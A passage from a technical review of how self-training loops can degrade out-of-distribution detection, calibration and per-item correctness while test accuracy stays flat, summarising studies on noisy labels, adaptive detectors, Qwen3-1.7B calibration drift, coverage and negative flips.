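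### Unfamiliar images in the unlabelled pool

The many OOD images in the pool may explain these falls. *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (2023) tested classifiers trained with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and unlabelled pools with increasing shares of CIFAR-100 images. FixMatch and UDA, two methods that learn from their own predictions on unlabelled data, lost no significant accuracy while that share was below 40%, but their AUROC with the energy score fell quickly as OOD images were added. The study compared pools rather than rounds of self-training, but it shows the same gap between accuracy and detection.

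*On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) helps explain why the problem grows. Pseudo-labels for ID images were spread evenly over the classes, but those for OOD images became increasingly concentrated in a few classes as training went on. In one run, the classifier eventually assigned every image from four unknown classes to a single known class. This concentration probably occurs because the labelled examples correct mistakes only on ID images. It fits the "dog" and "horse" labels that Augustin and Hein found on pictures of people.

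*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) studied models that keep training after deployment, often by making their own predictions more confident. When the incoming images included unknown classes, existing methods became less accurate on the known classes and worse at detecting the unknown ones.

### Wrong labels and low-confidence errors

A self-training loop would produce some wrong pseudo-labels even with a perfectly clean pool. Research on noisy labels, which aims to train accurate classifiers on data with many labelling mistakes, gives an idea of how such errors affect a model. Several of its methods closely resemble self-training because they replace suspicious labels with the model's own predictions.

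In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with seven such methods, froze them and measured OOD detection with the energy score. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 with 50% random label noise. It omits L2B because its accuracy was only 58.4%.

| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 0.761 | 0.639 |
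| UNICON | 77.6% | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 0.774 | 0.732 |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| RRL | 74.6% | 0.478 | 0.566 |

Among methods whose accuracies lie within five points of each other, near-OOD AUROC differs by less than 0.02 if RRL is excluded. Including RRL widens the range to 0.478–0.774. Far-OOD AUROC is better evidence that methods with similar accuracy can differ in detection, because its variation doesn't come from a single method. For example, DivideMix and LongReMix differ by 0.1 points in accuracy and by 0.12 in far-OOD AUROC.

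Mao and colleagues attribute poor detection to what they call uncertainty collapse. A classifier trained on noisy labels misclassifies some in-distribution (ID) images with low confidence, and these images receive scores similar to those of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, so a detector cannot tell the two apart. To locate the overlap, the researchers divided ID test images by whether the classifier was right and whether its confidence was above the median. For CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the AUROC against far-OOD images was about 0.9 for confident errors, 0.8 for right answers with low confidence and 0.5 for errors with low confidence.

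How much this matters depends on how many errors there are. If e is the test error, then

AUROC = (1 − e) × AUROC of right answers against OOD + e × AUROC of wrong answers against OOD.

For DivideMix, the AUROC for distinguishing misclassified test inputs from OOD inputs was about 0.71 after training on clean labels and about 0.50 after training on noisy ones. These figures come from separately trained classifiers, not successive rounds of self-training. A drop of this size would lower the overall AUROC by about 0.05 at a test error of 25%, but by only 0.01 at a test error of 5%.

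The same formula shows that uncertainty collapse cannot be the main cause of what Augustin and Hein saw. In their standard CIFAR-10 loop, the classifier got less than 4% of the test set wrong throughout. Even under the most extreme assumptions about those wrong answers, the AUROC of right answers against OOD inputs must have fallen from at least 0.92 in round 0 to at most 0.79 in round 3. The classifier had become as confident about many unfamiliar images as about images it classified correctly. A developer can distinguish this failure from low-confidence errors by computing the AUROC separately for right and wrong answers.

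The evidence for uncertainty collapse is also weaker on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In the breakdown for CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, wrong answers make up 67.6% of the test images. The implied accuracy of about 32% is far below that of any method in the table above, so the breakdown does little to explain why those methods differ. Mao and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a loss term that separates trusted training images from artificial outliers near class boundaries. For PSSCL on CIFAR-10 with human labelling mistakes, this raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.826 to 0.962 and accuracy by 1.6 points. The result fits their explanation, but more separation from outliers would probably improve detection regardless of why it was poor.

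Most of these results come from single runs, and the researchers present them as broad patterns. On datasets with real label errors, the most accurate method was not always the best at detection. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs, RRL had both the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC (0.977). On Animal-10N, ProMix had the highest accuracy (84.1%) with an AUROC of 0.830, while UNICON had the highest AUROC (0.872) with an accuracy of 71.7%. RRL's success on Food-101N also suggests that its poor detection on CIFAR-100 depends on the data as well as the method.

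Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) had already found the overlap between errors and OOD inputs in a larger study, *A noisy elephant in the room*. They applied 20 detectors to 396 classifiers, with three random seeds for each training setup. When people had mislabelled just 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUROC dropped by more than 5%. MSP typically separated wrong answers from OOD inputs no better than chance, however accurate the classifier was. Detectors that measure distances between features performed best.

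Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared different kinds of labelling mistakes at the same noise rate. Accuracy was similar, but OOD detection suffered most when the mistakes were random and usually less when they came from real annotators, who tend to mislabel ambiguous images. Pseudo-label errors, like annotators' errors, cluster on particular images, so experiments with random noise may overstate the harm from a closed-world loop. Those experiments don't cover the other danger, that the loop gives OOD images confident labels.

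### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Some earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. If that held generally, a flat test error would be some reassurance that OOD detection had not worsened. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this relationship in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, using 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the same ImageNet images with different methods. They applied 21 detectors to each classifier and used eight OOD sets.

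On average, detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall. Most of the models below that level were trained to resist adversarial attacks, which lowers accuracy. The decline above it is too slight to suggest that accurate models detect OOD inputs badly, and among ordinary accurate models, accuracy barely predicts detection performance.

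This is a reason to measure OOD detection in a self-training loop, since it provides information that test error doesn't. But Krumpl and colleagues also show that AUROC is easy to misread. Differences between types of OOD set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of model and detector explained another 21%, more than either the model or the detector alone. Some of the best detectors, such as ReAct and SCALE, rely on activation patterns typical of standard training and can do badly when a different training method changes those patterns. A fall in one detector's AUROC between rounds may therefore mean that the detector no longer suits the model, even though the features still separate ID from OOD inputs.

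Comparing several detectors helps to tell these cases apart. Krumpl and colleagues found that the performance of GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers with the values seen in training, varied comparatively little across training methods. If ReAct gets worse and GRAM does not, a mismatch is the more likely explanation. If both get worse on the same OOD images, the model has probably changed in a way that matters more broadly.

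Detectors also differ in how much they depend on whether the classifier is right. The first two columns below are from Krumpl and colleagues. The third applies the formula above to a ten-point fall in accuracy, with the values in the first two columns unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, right answers against OOD | AUROC, wrong answers against OOD | Loss of overall AUROC if accuracy falls by ten points |
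|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

With maximum softmax probability (MSP), part of any change in AUROC may reflect a change in accuracy. When test error is flat, a fall in AUROC must come from the scores themselves.

All 56 networks learned from true labels, and their training methods differed far more than successive rounds of a self-training loop usually do. The study therefore shows that changing the training method can affect detection, but it does not test the effect of self-training. Its results are a reason to keep augmentation and regularisation the same in every round, as Augustin and Hein did with their ResNet-50 classifiers.

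### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can also enter a self-training loop. Some detectors store inputs they have judged OOD and give a higher OOD score to new inputs that resemble them. No one checks these judgements, so they work like pseudo-labels. Balachandran (2026) studied this in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using fixed image, text and document features. Any classifier built on those features would keep the same test error, however bad the detector became.

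The detector adds a fixed share of each batch to its memory, choosing the inputs with the highest scores. OOD inputs often arrive in bursts, so many batches contain none. From those batches, the detector still adds the same share, all of it unusual ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then score higher, so the detector is more likely to add them later.

Let ρ be the share of the memory that is really ID. Balachandran found that the share of new additions that are ID was close to a straight line, a + bρ, with a ≈ 0.05 and b ≈ 0.945. The memory stops changing on average when ρ = a + bρ, which gives

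ρ = a / (1 − b) = 0.05 / 0.055 ≈ 0.91.

Without feedback, b would be 0 and only 5% of the memory would be wrong. The feedback multiplies that share by about 18. In the experiments, more than 90% of the inputs stored in the memory as OOD were actually ID when inputs came in bursts and OOD inputs were rare.

In streams with bursts and at most 10% OOD inputs, the detector lost an average of 0.163 in AUROC compared with a frozen version of itself, across 96 combinations of features and OOD data. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. When only 1% of the inputs were OOD, all 96 combinations got worse, one of them by 0.41. Rare OOD inputs are more dangerous because more batches contain only ID inputs. Detectors that store apparent ID inputs instead lost much less, 0.026 on average.

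Freezing the detector prevents this feedback, but the false alarm rate can still rise on new data. Balachandran set a cut-off on training data so that 10% of in-distribution inputs would raise a false alarm. On new in-distribution data the rate was 19.4%, because the features varied more than they had in training. Correcting for a shift in the features' average did not help. This happened without self-training, so a developer who sees false alarms double after a round cannot assume that the round caused it, since the round-0 model may have had the same rate on the same data.

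Unlabelled data cannot fully repair the cut-off either. If more inputs start to get high scores, the ID data may have changed, or OOD inputs that resemble unusual ID inputs may have arrived. Balachandran proves that the two cases can produce identical unlabelled data, so a method that guarantees few false alarms in the first case must miss some OOD inputs in the second. His method kept false alarms at 4.2% on average, but caught only about two thirds of the OOD inputs that a cut-off set with known ID data would have caught.

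Balachandran also stopped the memory from filling with wrong inputs by judging each candidate against a fixed reserve of in-distribution data, never against the memory itself. In the main experiments, at most 11% of the memory was then wrong. But the repaired memory did not improve detection, and the original score alone worked better at the same number of false alarms. A detector that updates itself therefore adds little to measuring a self-training loop, and its own decline could be mistaken for a decline in the model.

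### The missing closed-world experiment

Augustin and Hein provide direct evidence that detection can get worse from round to round while test error stays flat, but only for loops with an open-world pool. They also ran a closed-world loop on photographs of house numbers, in which test error was 1.54%, 1.53% and 1.52% in rounds 1 to 3. Test error this flat might hide degradation, but they report no detection results for this loop, so direct evidence for closed-world loops is still missing.

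An experiment could supply it by running three loops from the same round-0 classifier:

- a closed-world loop that trains on its own pseudo-labels;
- a loop that trains on the same selected images with their true labels;
- a loop that trains on its own pseudo-labels after the researchers add a known share of OOD images to the pool.

If AUROC fell only in the third loop, OOD images in the pool would be the cause. If it fell in the first loop but not the second, the cause would probably be wrong pseudo-labels. If it fell equally in all three, the cause would more likely be the additional training or the narrow selection of images, since the second loop has no wrong labels.

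Each loop would need at least five rounds and several random seeds, with the same training settings throughout. The OOD test images should include hand-checked near and far sets, and none of them should appear in the pool or help set a threshold. After every round, the researchers would compute AUROC with MSP, energy and at least one feature distance, separately for right and wrong answers. They would also count catches and false alarms at the round-0 threshold. Refitting the feature distances to each round's features would help distinguish a change in the final layer from a loss of information in the features.

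## Confidence: calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones

A model's confidence in its answers to ordinary test questions can also become less reliable while test error stays flat. Measuring this takes less work than measuring OOD detection because it needs only the existing test set and the probability the model gave each answer. This loss of reliability matters wherever a system acts on confident answers and passes the rest to a person.

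### Expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

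ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) × |accuracy in bin k − average confidence in bin k|,

where n_k is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Here is an example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.13. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 0.77 and accuracy is 0.68, so the model is overconfident by 0.09. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total instead of offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere.

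### Why ECE mixes two properties

ECE can rise because a model's confidence is too high or too low overall, or because its confidence is now only weakly related to whether it is right. The table shows four imaginary models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Each divides its answers into two groups of 50 and states one confidence level for each group.

| Model | Confidence in each group | Right answers in each group | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss | AUROC |
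|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.90, 0.50 | 45, 25 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Sharpened | 0.99, 0.70 | 45, 25 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Scrambled | 0.90, 0.50 | 35, 35 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.70, 0.70 | 35, 35 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The AUROC in the last column measures discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The sharpened model still discriminates as well as the calibrated one, but its confidence is too high. The scrambled model has the right average confidence, 0.70, but its confidence does not help find its mistakes. The sharpened and scrambled models both have a high ECE, so ECE alone cannot distinguish them. The uniform model has a perfect ECE, although its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

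The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = average of (confidence − group accuracy)² + average of group accuracy × (1 − group accuracy).

The first part measures miscalibration. The second shrinks as confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more cleanly. The parts are 0.024 and 0.170 for the sharpened model, and 0 and 0.210 for the uniform model.

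Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. In the table, the outcome is whether the answer was right or wrong. For a classifier, it is normally the true class, which makes log-loss the same as the cross-entropy used in training. A wrong answer has a log-loss of 1.2 at 70% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average. Log-loss also combines calibration and ranking, so two models can score almost the same for different reasons, as the sharpened and uniform models do.

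Log-loss can get worse even while test error improves. When Guo and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log-loss rose. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

### Temperature, and why raw ECE misleads

Temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence by dividing every logit by the same number T before computing probabilities:

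p_c = exp(f_c / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T).

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Neither changes the order of the classes for each input, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

Developers usually choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log-loss on a separate set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best value if the model gets at least one of those examples wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit pushes T towards zero and the model towards complete certainty. A very small calibration set can therefore make overconfidence worse, because the model is more likely to get every example right.

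In the earlier example of two normal curves, five rounds of self-training multiplied the log-odds of every prediction by 1.67. Setting the temperature T to 1.67 would restore the original confidence exactly. The sharpened model above has roughly the same problem, but no temperature could repair the scrambled one.

Many models are already overconfident before self-training begins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models. Qwen3-1.7B, the starting model in Sumit and colleagues' experiment, is an extreme case. It answered 57.3% of the test questions correctly, but its average confidence was 96.3%, giving an ECE of 0.391.

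Anything that lowers such a model's confidence also lowers its ECE. If self-training led it to state a confidence of 0.80 for every answer, its ECE would drop to about 0.23, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Sumit and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the model before they measure any change. They fit a temperature T₀ to the round-0 model on a random half of the test questions and apply the same T₀ to the round-5 model. On the other half they compute

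calibration drift = average confidence at T₀ − accuracy.

They then swap the halves and average the two results. Positive drift means the model has become more confident than its calibrated starting point justifies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 comparison of image classifiers, supports this approach. It found that temperature scaling removes a major confounder that can hide differences in calibration between models.

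Drift can also miss degradation. The scrambled model would show no drift, because its average confidence equals its accuracy. A developer therefore needs to measure discrimination as well.

### Five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit and colleagues measured the model's confidence on the 600 multiple-choice test questions using the log-probability of the answer letter, corrected for the model's general preference for some letters. The round-5 figures are averages over three random seeds.

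| Measure | Round 0 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Raw ECE | 0.391 | 0.406 |

Accuracy fell by about four questions out of 600, and the change in AUROC was within noise for every seed. Calibration drift was +0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds. That standard deviation understates the uncertainty because all the seeds used the same questions. The choice of questions alone gives accuracy a standard error of about 0.02.

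Raw ECE hardly reflected the change because average confidence, at 96.3%, had little room to rise. ECE after calibration was not much more sensitive, rising from 0.074 in round 0 to 0.090 in round 5. With 300 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 to 0.07 by chance. Drift is less affected by this noise because it averages over all the questions before taking the difference.

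The model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones declined most clearly among the answers it was most confident about. Average precision measures this part of the ranking. To compute it, the developer sorts the answers from most to least confident, finds the share of answers at or above each right answer that are right, and averages those shares. If the order is right, wrong, right, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. An early mistake lowers more of these shares than a late one, so it reduces average precision more.

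Average precision fell by 0.029 to 0.050, depending on the seed, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for every seed. A random ranking would score about 0.57, so the model lost about a sixth of its advantage over chance. Of its 120 most confident answers, an average of 104 were right in round 0 and 96 in round 5. AUROC did not show this decline because it gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers. The decline is probably the most important result in the table for a system that acts only on its most confident answers, and changing the temperature is unlikely to fix it.

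The precision of the stored confidences also mattered. At round 0, the model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions, so many of them would have tied if stored as ordinary probabilities. Any change that made the model less confident would then have broken ties, which could have raised AUROC even if the model had not become better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The researchers' full-precision log-probabilities left no ties.

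### Why the model became more confident

The earlier result that exact samples from a model give an expected gradient of zero is easiest to see with only two possible answers. Let the model give answer A a probability of p, and let z be the log-odds of A. Training on A raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and training on B lowers it in proportion to p. The model samples A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is proportional to

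p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0.

Top-p sampling upsets this balance. If A has a probability of 96%, a sampler that keeps only the top 95% of the probability always picks A. The expected change is then proportional to 0.04 instead of zero, and is always towards greater confidence. As the model sharpens, the sampler also discards a larger share of the model's entropy. In the experiment, it preserved 81% of the entropy in round 0 and 64% in round 5.

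Training on each answer twice causes a different problem. The calculation holds only for answers sampled from the current model, and the first pass changes the model. Suppose the model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, and each pass moves ten percentage points towards whichever answer it sampled. Over many questions, neither answer gains on average, but the model becomes more one-sided on every question. Its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 after one pass and to 0.611 after two, so the second pass makes the total drop about four times as large.

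Sumit and colleagues tested both causes by measuring how much of its entropy the model kept per round on the answers it generated:

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% |
| Without top-p sampling | 85.6% |
| Half the answers, each used twice | 88.1% |
| Every answer used once | 94.4% |
| Every answer used once, without top-p sampling | 100.3% |

The loop with half the answers took as many training steps as the loop that used every answer once, so less training explains some, but not all, of the improvement from a single pass.

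Stable entropy in the generated answers did not guarantee stable calibration, so entropy cannot replace measuring confidence on test questions. The last loop in the table, run with only one seed, ended with a drift of −0.073 on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts with high probability makes it more confident, while training on tokens it is uncertain about has the competing effect of making it less confident.

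Ordinary pseudo-labels for a classifier work like an extreme form of truncation. If the model gives "frog" a probability of 90%, the pseudo-label treats it as certain. A loop can avoid this by training on all the class probabilities, known as soft labels. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) did this for ten generations on CIFAR-100, training each new network only on the previous one's probabilities. The networks became less confident on the training images, while test accuracy and test log-loss both improved. Whether a loop makes a model more or less confident therefore depends on how it uses the model's predictions.

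### What the remedies changed

Some methods for preventing model collapse try to limit overconfidence directly. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that overconfidence in generated data creates a feedback loop. Their truncated cross-entropy loss ignores any training token that the model already predicts with more than a set probability, such as 90%. They found that this delayed the loss of factual knowledge, but they evaluated it using benchmark scores and similarity to the original text, and did not measure calibration.

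Sumit and colleagues measured how this method and several others affected confidence. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading out its predictions. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability, so tokens the model is confident about count less. With γ = 2, a token at 90% has a weight of 0.01 and one at 30% has a weight of 0.49. One loop trained on two full samples per question, and another replaced half the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The results below are averages over three seeds.

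| Training loop | AUROC | Average precision | Calibration drift | Change in raw ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.741 | +0.049 | +0.015 |
| Every answer used once | 0.727 | 0.781 | −0.017 | −0.001 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | 0.767 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.000 | +0.014 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | 0.811 | −0.132 | −0.034 |
| Two full samples per question | 0.742 | 0.798 | −0.069 | −0.010 |
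| Half reference answers | 0.720 | 0.784 | −0.190 | −0.072 |

Accuracy stayed between 0.563 and 0.569 in all seven loops, so test error would have shown almost none of these differences. Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and using each answer once all kept drift small, but none of them raised AUROC significantly above the standard loop. Focal loss and two samples per question did raise it, but with a large negative drift. With three seeds, the researchers could not show that focal loss improved discrimination more than simply training less did.

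Adding reference answers was the best of these changes by raw ECE, but it also produced the largest drift. Without temperature correction, the model was still very overconfident, though less so than before. With the round-0 temperature, it had become underconfident by 19 percentage points. Drift therefore measures the harm to a system that keeps its old calibration, but it is not very informative about one that recalibrates after every round.

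Selecting training data by confidence had the opposite effect. When the loop kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This result comes from a single seed, but it is a warning for pseudo-label loops, which usually select data this way.

### Recalibration without labels

Refitting the temperature after each round normally requires labelled data. Sumit and colleagues also tried entropy matching, which needs no labels. After each round, they chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy on the test questions equal to that of the calibrated round-0 model.

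| Training loop | ECE with round-0 temperature | ECE with entropy matching | ECE with temperature refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Reference answers only, 8B model | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

The standard loop is a weak test of entropy matching, because even refitting on labels hardly improved its ECE. The loops with larger drift are a better test, and there entropy matching worked about as well as refitting on labels. The one clear exception was a loop with label smoothing, which trains on softened labels. Its ECE was 0.102 with entropy matching and 0.081 with labels, perhaps because smoothing changed the shape of the predictions as well as their temperature.

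With entropy matching, the researchers could also combine good discrimination with reasonable calibration. After recalibration, the model trained with focal loss had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. These values differ slightly from those before recalibration because, when questions have more than two options, rescaling by a temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

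Mattei and Loureiro show that at the temperature that minimises log-loss on labelled data, the model's average log-loss equals its average entropy. Entropy matching therefore finds the right temperature if the model's lowest log-loss under rescaling is the same as in round 0. If self-training has damaged discrimination, that log-loss is higher, and entropy matching leaves the model overconfident.

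Entropy matching would fail on the imaginary scrambled model above. That model has the same average entropy as the calibrated one, 0.51, so matching would leave it unchanged, with an ECE of 0.20. The method worked for Sumit and colleagues because their loops preserved accuracy and most of the ranking. A developer needs some labelled data to know whether another loop does the same.

### Whether calibration fails before accuracy

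If calibration reliably got worse a few rounds before accuracy did, developers could use it as an early warning. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, make this claim. They fine-tuned Pythia language models on mixtures of original data and up to 50% unfiltered model-generated data, for at most three iterations. These are their results for a 6.9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with 30% generated data:

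| Stage | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Iteration 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| Iteration 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| Iteration 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply in iteration 1, while accuracy did not fall significantly until iteration 2. Du and colleagues report that a rise of more than 50% in ECE predicted a significant loss of accuracy in the next iteration with 91% precision and 87% recall. If this result holds up, such a rise would be a very useful early warning.

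Their own figures make the claim hard to accept. Elsewhere they report an accuracy of 19.3% for the same model, task, mixture and iteration, and call the drop significant. If that figure is right, accuracy fell at the same time as calibration and there was no early warning. The introduction also gives the lead as two to three generations and the conclusion as one to two iterations, while the table shows one. The experiment could not have shown a lead of three, because ECE could first rise in iteration 1 and the experiment ended with iteration 3.

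The precision and recall also rest on few cases. Only six combinations of task and mixture went beyond the first iteration, all with the same model, and Du and colleagues do not appear to have tested their 50% threshold on new data. Accuracy was also harder to measure than the comparison implies. With 1,319 problems and an accuracy near 24%, a drop has to reach about three percentage points to stand out from noise if the two measurements are independent, so accuracy could have started to fall undetected in iteration 1.

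Sumit and colleagues originally designed their experiment to test this same claim. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs, requiring a calibration change of at least 0.02 and correcting for the use of several calibration measures. One of the three seeds supported the claim, and the other two were inconclusive because raw calibration had changed too little. Accuracy did not degrade in any run, so the supportive seed shows only that calibration can change while accuracy does not, and not that a fall in accuracy would have followed.

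In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models grew more overconfident as they repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers. They tested a Llama 2 chat model and a version of Llama trained for reasoning on a wide range of exam questions. By the fifth round, both models had become less accurate on the answers they were most confident about. This is weak evidence about self-training loops, because most of the experiments used repeated prompting without training. The fine-tuning experiments used another group's dataset, and they improved calibration for the Llama 2 model but worsened it for the other. Accuracy changed too, so the degradation was not always hidden.

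Huang and colleagues are also inconsistent about when to recalibrate. Their abstract recommends recalibrating after every round, but in their detailed results, calibrating once after all the rounds gave the lowest ECE. Their experiments therefore don't settle how often a developer should refit the temperature.

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from a study of ordinary fine-tuning on true labels. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained five language models on one task after another and measured coverage. For a system that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, coverage is the share of test inputs for which the set includes the true label. The set contains every label whose probability is above a threshold, which the developer chooses aiming for 90% coverage.

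Sharpening can reduce coverage without changing any answer. Suppose the model gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, the third label is correct, and the prediction set includes every label above a 10% threshold. The set contains all three labels. If self-training doubles the logits, the probabilities become 81%, 14% and 5%, and the correct label drops out of the set. The top answer is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change.

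In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% over a sequence of language tasks, while its accuracy fell three percentage points. Across all the classification experiments, the loss of coverage averaged about 3.4 times the loss of accuracy. That ratio compares losses at the end of training, so it does not show that coverage fell first. Shihab and colleagues say that coverage deteriorates several steps before accuracy, but in the run they describe in most detail, average accuracy stayed within five points of its starting value throughout.

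Some tasks in that run started with accuracy near or below chance, so flat accuracy on them is not evidence that the model kept an ability. On one task with three possible labels, coverage fell from 87% to 34% after the model trained on an unrelated task. Accuracy changed by two points, but it had started at 30%, which is below chance. Two other tasks with large falls in coverage had two possible labels and starting accuracies of 39% and 49%.

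The loss of coverage came largely from outdated thresholds, a problem similar to that of fixed cut-offs in OOD detection. In the hardest sequence for Llama-3 8B, coverage was 33.1 points too low with the old thresholds. Refitting a threshold for each task on 200 labelled examples reduced the shortfall to 1.8 points. Refitting a temperature for each task reduced it only to 11.4 points, so the predictions had changed in ways that a single temperature per task could not correct.

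Refitting the threshold can restore coverage even for a model that has become much worse, because the sets can include more labels. A model that guesses among three labels reaches 90% coverage if it nearly always returns all of them. Developers who use coverage to monitor a self-training loop therefore also need to record the average set size, and to measure coverage with both the round-0 threshold and a refitted one.

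## Problems gained and lost behind an unchanged average

Gains and losses can cancel in a total, as Reitich's GPT-4 example showed, so a developer has to keep the result for every test item in every round. The losses still matter because test items are often not interchangeable. As Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

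### Negative flips and compressed models

Researchers first studied this problem in software updates. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an item a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one does not:

negative flip rate = number of negative flips / number of test items.

Two ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one classifier with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

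A less accurate model has more room for negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also divide the rate by the value it would have if the two models' mistakes were independent:

relative rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − old error) × new error).

Two ResNet-18 classifiers had error rates of 30.2% and 30.3%, with a negative flip rate of 6.4% and a relative rate of 30%. They therefore shared most of their mistakes, but the new classifier misclassified about one in eleven of the images that the old one had classified correctly.

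Starting from the same weights does not prevent negative flips. Two classifiers of plant and animal photographs, both fine-tuned from one pretrained network, had a negative flip rate of 7.8%. *ELODI* (2022) reports that the flips typically include high-confidence mistakes. Yan and colleagues reduced the rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, with almost the same error, by training the new ResNet-18 to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one had classified correctly.

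*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in language models compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance between gains and losses to the gap in probability between a model's top two options. The gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so its wrong answers change more often. This can offset the fact that, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. It loses 30 right answers. If half of the 60 changed wrong answers become right, it also gains 30.

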